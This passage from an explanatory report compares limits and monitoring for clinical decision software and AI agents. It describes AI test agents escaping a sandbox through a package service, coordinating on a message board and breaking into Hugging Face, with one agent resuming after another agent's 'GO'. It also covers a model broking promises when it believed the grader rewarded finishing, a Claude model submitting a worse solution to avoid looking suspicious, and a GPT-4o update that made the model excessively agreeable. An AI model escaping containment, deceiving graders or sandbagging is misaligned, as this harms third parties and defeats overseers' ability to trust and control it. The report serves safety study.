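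Another approach is to replace the human reviewer with a language model. *Trusting the Tool* has language models look for security flaws in software with a conventional code-analysis tool, and examines whether they rely too much on the tool's assurances. It also tries remedies like those tested on people, such as committing to an answer first. A language model doesn't get bored as a Patriot crew does, or lose its skills through lack of practice. If it still defers to its tools, boredom and lost skills can't be the whole explanation, and part of the problem may lie in the job of checking something that is usually right. The test isn't conclusive, though, because a model trained on human writing may have learned from people to defer.

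## Do limits on what a system can do still hold?

Most of the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment let a dangerous command through, so restricting an agent in advance may be safer than relying on someone to catch its mistakes. People can limit an AI system's *competence*, which is what it is able to do, or its *authority*, which is what they let it access. The three-point sepsis alert has little competence, since it can only add up points. A language model that reads patient records may be able to give detailed information about drugs, but it can't order any without a password for the drug-ordering system.

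A system with very little competence can still have far too much authority. Michigan let MiDAS, a crude program, accuse people of fraud on its own. Better software might have made fewer false accusations, but even MiDAS couldn't have made any by itself if Michigan hadn't given it that authority.

### Rules and operating domains

The Saudi sepsis alert cannot prescribe antibiotics because it has no rules for doing so. Rule-based systems have this limit on competence built in, but they fail abruptly on anything their rules don't cover. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before then. MYCIN's lack of authority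 made up for this gap in its competence. It could only advise a physician, whom McCarthy expected to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

A trained model has no such edge, because it returns an answer for any input in the right format. Developers therefore approve an *operating domain*, the conditions in which they have evidence that the system works. For a self-driving car this might be certain streets in dry weather, and for a medical model, adult patients at particular hospitals. The model often can't detect when an input falls outside that domain. Engineers call an input that differs from the training data *out-of-distribution*.

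In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it scored the one with pneumonia higher 93% of the time on new images from the same institutions, but only 82% of the time on images from Indiana. About a third of the images from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could do well partly by recognising the hospital. A separate test showed that networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly. That shortcut didn't help on the Indiana images, but the network still produced scores as usual.

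Some models, such as COMPOSER, check their inputs, but such a check can only catch differences in what it measures. A geographic limit is weaker still. The Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe was on an approved test route, but she was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, where Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians.

### Measuring what a foundation model can do

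A foundation model has no rule book and no single task, and nobody has a list of what it can do. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computation in its training as a rough measure of what it can do. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then take extra precautions, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

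Engineers can estimate the figure before training begins:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The EU rule has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can change the figure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, bases its scope partly on the EU's category and partly on a California law whose threshold is ten times higher. Both thresholds determine which developers have to take precautions, but neither caps what a model can do.

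Computation used after training makes the training total less informative. A company can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, and neither adds to that total. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so ten million tokens of reasoning would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations for the model above, one five-millionth of the EU threshold.

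That extra reasoning can matter a great deal for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In its technical report, OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its environment and join other agents in breaking the rules. Some of the agents had reasoning budgets far larger than any OpenAI offers its customers. A threshold based on training would give a model the same risk rating whether it ran for a minute or a week.

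Developers can test for dangerous abilities directly instead, and tighten their safeguards when a model crosses a *capability threshold*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest isolation rules. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

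This has an advantage over counting operations, because preliminary evidence about the ability itself was enough to trigger the precautions. But it depends on the tests being right, and the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, ExploitGym, could mislead in several ways. In ExploitGym, agents have to break into pieces of software by using a particular flaw in each. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, which could mean that the models lack the skill or that the tasks are impossible. A high score could also mislead, because agents worked out how to calculate the answers without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers.

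OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. So testing whether a model needs strong containment can itself require strong containment.

The timing of tests is another problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed and staff discovered only by using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers who see only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants AI companies to give outside testers the same access as employees. It tests AI models itself, so it has an interest in getting that access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute because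 OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI has since moved towards checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

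### Refusal training and removing knowledge

When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can train the model to refuse requests that would use it. This training usually leaves the ability in the model and limits only whether the model uses it.

Refusals have become harder to get around, at least for some models and some dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Those safeguards included separate filters as well as refusal training, so the model's own refusals may account for only part of the improvement.

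The Hugging Face incident tested refusal in agents that worked for days among other agents. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents did refuse to take part, and a few even tried to stop others from transferring private data. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest outside account.)

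About 95% of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had not prepared for release, so this may be weak evidence of how well a finished product would refuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Even that reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. If 1,000 of 10,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten.

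Developers can try to limit a model's competence itself by removing dangerous knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that they could undo leading unlearning methods with 16 steps of further training. The methods had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without destroying it. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

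Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. These were small models, and the method may suit biology better than hacking, since much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write or repair it.

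O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model that was not trained on the dangerous material can still use it if someone supplies it in a prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. So limiting a model's knowledge depends partly on limiting what it can access. ExploitGym agents that got onto the internet did this kind of research, reading the paper and code behind the test to learn how its makers scored it.

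### The break-in at Hugging Face

A *sandbox* is a computing environment in which a system can run programs without affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's sandboxes for the hacking test had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. Agents used this service as a message board, then exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through it.

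Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They believed the scoring program would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would show them how to get around it. OpenAI wasn't using that kind of scoring program, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

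The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, using further unknown flaws and login details that other people had accidentally made public. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and, the next day, connected it to the break-in. It reports no effect on its customers' data.

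The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. That conclusion is reasonably secure, because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their unedited chains of thought. The researchers were less sure of the finer details, because the records were so long that they had other AI agents read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

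### A failed limit or a badly enforced one

There is a good case that OpenAI simply enforced its limits badly. In May, agents built their first message board using a shared login that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Later that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an agent test that was using the package service improperly, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. The service broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. When OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the managers responsible for the security response still did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives much the same reading of OpenAI's technical report.

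OpenAI also hadn't applied its existing monitors to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is probably too favourable to the monitors, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of exactly this behaviour. No one has independently checked the claim, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

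On the other hand, OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and it fixed the known problems before restarting the tests. Within about a day, the agents had found another way out. Ordinary software that lacks a permission doesn't usually look for another way to do the job, but these agents did, and there were a great many of them.

A simple calculation shows why the numbers matter. Suppose a flaw is so obscure that any one agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If the agents search independently, the chance that at least one of *n* agents finds it is:

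*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ*

For 10,000 agents this comes to 63%. Adding a second barrier with an equally obscure flaw cuts the chance that any agent gets past both to about 0.01%, if each has to do it alone. But if an agent that gets past the first barrier can tell the others how, all 10,000 can start on the second, and the chance that at least one gets past both rises to about 40%. Judging by this example, whose numbers are invented, OpenAI's failure to keep its agents apart may have done as much harm as its failure to keep them off the internet.

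Bad enforcement can also make a trained system harder to contain, whereas a conventional program stays the same if it gets access it shouldn't have. OpenAI trained the prototype during the weeks when agents could misuse the package service, and found that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. The agents tried to probe forbidden parts of the environment more often as training went on. So the agents in July may have been better at finding gaps partly because OpenAI had left gaps open earlier.

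Limits on authority still worked at two points in the incident. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents by taking away their access. As with ordinary software, both measures worked because a program can't use what it can't reach. OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes that least privilege and isolation remain "as vital as ever" but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Engineers now have to enforce limits more carefully, because a small mistake in permissions that might have gone unnoticed for years with ordinary software can lead to a break-in within days.

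### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began by removing the package service from its research environment. It also blocked all outgoing connections there at first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the longer-term arrangement. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The most capable models now train without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what each agent may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they automatically alert the security team and stop the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that staff can also use.

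OpenAI doesn't rely on the same protections throughout a model's life:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | The model's own training, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | The model's own training, filters, and investigation of suspicious use afterwards |

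Research gets the strictest isolation partly because the models there haven't finished their safety training. They may also work in much larger groups than customers can use. For example, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the barriers to find weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026), the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better to find these routes in a test than after an attack, but finding them gives little reason to think no others exist.

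On 20 September, during ordinary training, one agent had already exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, though Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, criticises how long the agent kept running. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. The barrier had failed again, although detection had improved a great deal since July, when the agents had been online for more than a week before OpenAI connected them to the break-in.

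Isolation this strict is possible only while nobody needs the model to do ordinary work. For internal use, OpenAI gives its models access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, because employees would find the models of little use without that access. The company calls this a major change in risk. A customer who wants an agent to book travel or repair a live website also has to accept some risk to get the work done, and can withhold only the access that the job doesn't require.

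## Can outputs be monitored in the same way for every system?

The simplest monitoring records only what goes into a system, what comes out and how often. People can count a system's alerts without understanding how it works, so this practice should carry over to new kinds of AI better than most. But someone has to choose what to count, and the method depends on the system not adjusting its behaviour to suit the count.

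### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Even a simple rule can fail for years. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken it for at least a year. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced the alert's failure to November 2009, when the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 but nobody updated the alert, which kept looking for 40.

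At first this made no difference, because patients already on the drug kept the old code and new patients wouldn't have triggered the alert for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced the old ones. In February 2013 one of the researchers happened to pick this alert for a software demonstration, and it failed to appear for test patients who should have set it off. Staff fixed it the next day.

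The researchers then plotted the daily count of all 201 active alerts and found another silent failure. They also investigated two faults that users had reported.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 missing alerts in over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | On the graph, after the alert had started working again |
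| All reminders | A software upgrade had a side effect | 859,182 extra alerts in a few days | Users complained at once |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | A separate drug database failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

The same patient can trigger an alert many times, so the faults affected far fewer patients than these figures suggest. The difference between the missing and extra alerts is still striking. Doctors soon notice when the software recommends a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, as it did after the upgrade, but they have little reason to notice a reminder that doesn't appear.

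Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 physicians in charge of hospital information systems. All but two had seen such a malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. Only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts were performing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that many hospitals relied on user complaints, which are a poor way to find missing alerts.

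### How a count exposes a fault

A *control chart* plots a count over time and marks the range it should normally stay within. If events occur independently at a steady rate, their count varies by roughly the square root of its average, and engineers usually set the limits at three times that:

*control limits = average ± 3 × √average*

An alert that appears 100 times a day on average would have limits of 70 and 130. A day with 60 alerts would call for an investigation. A fall to 90 would stay inside the limits, so engineers also look for runs of days on the same side of the average. If a count is equally likely to land above or below its average, the chance that eight given days in a row all fall below it is 1 in 256.

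Runs matter most for rare alerts. If an alert averages four a day, the lower limit is 4 − 6 = −2, so the alert could stop completely without crossing it. The same is true for any average of nine a day or fewer. Real counts are also less regular than the formula assumes. The Boston hospital's alerts dropped every weekend and increased over the years, and the researchers had to allow for both when they estimated how many were missing.

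Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried control charts on five years of records from a hospital in Portland, Oregon. One of the hospital's alerts directed doctors who ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to an approved set of orders. The alert fired only when doctors chose a placeholder entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance, staff added the real drug to the list, doctors began choosing it instead, and the alert went from firing at least 60 times a month to fewer than 10. The rules about runs detected the drop, but no single month crossed the outer limits, perhaps because the faulty months had widened them.

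The charts suited 154 of the hospital's 226 alerts. They flagged 62 of these, including 18 of the 19 that an expert had picked out by eye. The expert had also picked two alerts that didn't suit the charts. Of these 21 suspicious alerts, four had malfunctioned, eight had changed for good reasons and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before. Checking 62 alerts over five years comes to about one a month, which seems a reasonable amount of work for finding such malfunctions.

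### Faults that a count can miss

A control chart detects change, so it is little use for finding an alert that was wrong from the start. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults in which software didn't properly allow for how patients take a drug. For example, some hospitals' alerts recommended beta-blockers for heart patients but didn't appear for anyone using glaucoma eye drops that contain timolol, a beta-blocker. The software wrongly counted the eye drops as a substitute for the heart drug.

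Users' comments exposed three of the nine faults. One comment read "cyclosporine is eye drops!" An audit exposed another fault. In a further case, an alert about smoking treatment wrongly skipped smokers who used a nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray contains varenicline, which was already sold as a drug to help people stop smoking. One of the researchers found this fault by checking the alert after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. The alert's daily count had barely moved, perhaps because so few patients were using the spray.

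The Mayo Clinic's screening method combines override counts with the judgement of people who know the wards. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,500 alerts that interrupt hospital staff and ranked them by how often staff overrode them in the first half of 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Override counts were stable for eight of these and had risen sharply for the other three. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff then reviewed the top alerts. The panel didn't recognise one of them, so the team interviewed the people who built and used it.

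That alert warned that a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides had jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The team could locate the problem from the override count but needed interviews to explain it. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and many of the nurses at that site were new and thought that checking isolation rules was someone else's job. The team recommended a silent version of the alert for infection-control staff only.

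### When the world changes and the model does not

The Mayo Clinic's alert went wrong because its surroundings changed, and trained models face this danger more generally. *Drift* is a change in the patients, their treatment or the way staff record data that makes a model's learned patterns less reliable. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) also recommends control charts for detecting drift. The charts would track the size of the model's errors as well as its inputs, which the San Diego hospitals already track for COMPOSER. A change in the inputs may be harmless, and errors can grow even when the inputs look normal, for example if new treatment guidelines mean that the same drug history no longer predicts the same blood pressure.

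Counting alerts also carries over directly. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a trained model for shingles vaccination reminders. The developers logged the number of alerts each day and could search the logs for the cause if the number departed from its usual pattern. As in Boston, this works because a broken data feed changes the count whether the software uses rules or a trained model.

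A model that predicts badly can also produce a steady number of alerts. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's first sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all patients. To learn this, the hospital had to compare the alerts with what happened to the patients, since counting alerts every day would not have shown it.

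*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same measure ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83% in tests at other hospitals. Epic's replacement did clearly better than the old version when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients at four health systems. The new model scored between 82% and 92%, and the old one between 65% and 84%. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, about twice the old model's share. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

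Comparing alerts with outcomes is hard because hospitals don't agree on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They found 5,832 cases by one definition, 3,881 by another and 2,366 by the third. The new Epic model's score on the measure above was 89%, 85% or 94%, depending on the definition. They detected no drift, but they followed the model for less than six months.

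Treatment can also hide whether a warning was right. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are about to have a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and 60 of them would have had one. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent half of those falls, only 30 occur. The model's apparent accuracy drops from 60% to 30%, although its predictions are as good as before. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective model will therefore seem to decay faster.

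The error can go the other way with sepsis. Doctors who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues' definition counts those orders as evidence of infection. The sepsis rates in their study didn't rise after the new model arrived, so the effect was probably small. A hospital could avoid both problems by hiding the warnings for a random group of patients, but that would withhold information that might save them. Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by testing the model before any clinician could see its scores, which is possible only until the hospital starts using the model.

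### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

A sepsis score is one number, which staff can eventually compare with a diagnosis. A chatbot's answers can go wrong in so many ways that the developer has to decide which failures to measure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

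OpenAI said on 2 May that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for excessive agreement and put more weight on the favourable numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

The training had made those numbers less trustworthy. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The trial with users then measured something very close to what the training rewarded, so a control chart of thumbs-up ratings might well have shown an improvement.

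Monitoring after the release caught the problem far faster than in Boston, where the amiodarone fault lasted more than three years. Users could see the problem with the update and complained, which is also largely why the Boston hospital quickly discovered its *extra* alerts. An update that left out a useful warning would have been much harder to notice. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over concerns it can't fully measure, even if trials with users look good.

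### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Nobody at OpenAI has suggested that GPT-4o was trying to pass its tests. A more capable model might learn to do that, because a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores its answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The study's definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a finished product.

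Monitoring outputs can't normally show whether a model is following the grader or the developer. If the grader rewards honesty and the developer wants honesty, the model will give the same honest answers either way. The answers will differ only if the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, so the researchers tried to give it that belief.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preferences, so neither copy could imitate an example. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because the model might have disbelieved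 claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

Both copies then faced the same coding task, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but can finish the job only by breaking the promise. The measure is simple:

*gap = promises broken if the grader rewards finishing − promises broken if it rewards honesty*

Højmark and colleagues applied this to two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

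| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. So believing that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to make a mostly dishonest model look honest on this task. Someone who monitored only the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time would have had little reason to worry. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

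The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with an invented EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more strongly. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at learning from documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

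To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different known authority. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leaders. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. A change between versions of one model is therefore better evidence than a single reading. The o3 result also comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions that OpenAI never released. It shows that ordinary training can produce this tendency, but not how strong it is in products people use.

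### When a model recognises the test

Some models recognized more direct versions of the experiment as tests. One reasoned that it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Both answers look like good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such reasoning happens but not how often.

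Anthropic's reports on its own models, which Højmark and colleagues cite, add to the evidence. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In another case, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

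A control chart would be no help there. Unlike the amiodarone alert, the model had chosen a result that would fall inside the limits.

Monitoring can still prevent harm from a reward-seeking model, because the model has a reason to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour it expects a monitor to catch. But its good record is then weak evidence of how it would behave where it expects no check, or where it is mistaken about how it will be scored, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

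Overseers can make such a record more informative by checking things the model doesn't itself report. In the promise experiment, a supervisor who read only the model's messages could have missed the deception. A log of the model's tool use would have exposed it, as long as the model couldn't alter the log.

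## Can a system's reasoning be monitored after the architecture changes?

A log of a system's actions may show a mistake only after it has happened. An overseer who can follow the system's reasoning has a chance to catch the mistake earlier. People have monitored reasoning this way since the first expert systems, but it works only if the system's design makes the reasoning readable.

### MYCIN's explanations

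MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, asked a physician questions about a patient and applied several hundred rules to the answers. One rule was, roughly, that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*. A physician who wanted to know why MYCIN had asked a question could type "WHY", and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, the physician could type "HOW" to see the rules that had led to it.

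The explanation was the computation itself. MYCIN had no other route to its conclusion, so a physician who spotted a bad rule had found a cause of the error, and an engineer who corrected that rule changed what MYCIN would do next time. A patient reader could even redo the arithmetic. When two rules with strengths *a* and *b* supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them like this:

*combined strength = a + b(1 − a)*

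Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 therefore gave 0.82.

The printed rules didn't always include the medical reasons behind them. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but the rule left out the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A physician could see what MYCIN had done without learning why.

Trained models have no such rules to print. A hospital could print every number inside COMPOSER, the neural network that predicts sepsis, and a nurse would learn nothing from them, so developers add explanations afterwards. Some methods calculate which inputs affected a score most, and others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

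These explanations are weaker than MYCIN's because they come from a second calculation, which can misrepresent the first. If the simple model matched the complicated one in every case, the hospital could use the simple one instead. Where the two differ, the explanation describes something the real model didn't do. This is a problem wherever clinicians are legally expected to be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

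### Why transformers write out their reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought while working towards an answer, which gives overseers something to read again. A person or another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a promising but fragile opportunity. They accept that some misbehaviour will get past such a monitor, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect whether the chain of thought can be monitored.

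A transformer needs its chain of thought to solve long problems, so the text can be more than an explanation added afterwards. But the text isn't a list of the rules the model executed, and the model can compute something different from what it writes.

A transformer writes one token at a time, passing numbers up through a stack of layers to produce each one. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed, both for the current token and for all earlier ones. A result from a higher layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads that token back in. So a model with 60 layers can do 60 layers of computation in a row, and if a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results.

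The limit applies to steps that must happen one after another. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but if enough people add pairs at the same time, they finish in 10 rounds. A transformer can do a lot of this parallel work without writing anything. Other problems don't split up so well, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that planning in an uncertain world is one of them if widely believed mathematical conjectures hold. This is encouraging because overseers most want to see plans, although a short plan could still fit within one pass through the layers.

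People can usually understand a model's chain of thought because the model first learned to write by imitating people. Later training, which rewards correct answers, gives the model less reason to write as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far influenced chains of thought less than imitation has, but that this could change if developers do much more of it.

### Opaque serial depth

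Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a measurement called *opaque serial depth*. It is the longest run of step-by-step computation a system can do without passing through a state people can read, such as a written token. To count the steps, they treat the system as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count operations that can happen at the same time as one step.

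They illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces any negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input, replace negatives | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in pairs, replace negatives | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
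| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in pairs | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total depth is 9. Widening the network adds little depth. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer, each addition would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the total would rise only to 25.

Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. The size limit rules out a giant table of answers to every possible input, which would need few steps. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably impractical, so researchers count the steps in a known circuit, which gives an upper limit on the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper limit is 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper limit is only 2.6 times as high.

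For a comparison between architectures, let *L* be the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, and *D* how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Ignoring constant factors, the upper limits are:

*transformer: L(log T + log D)*

*recurrent network: (L + T) log D*

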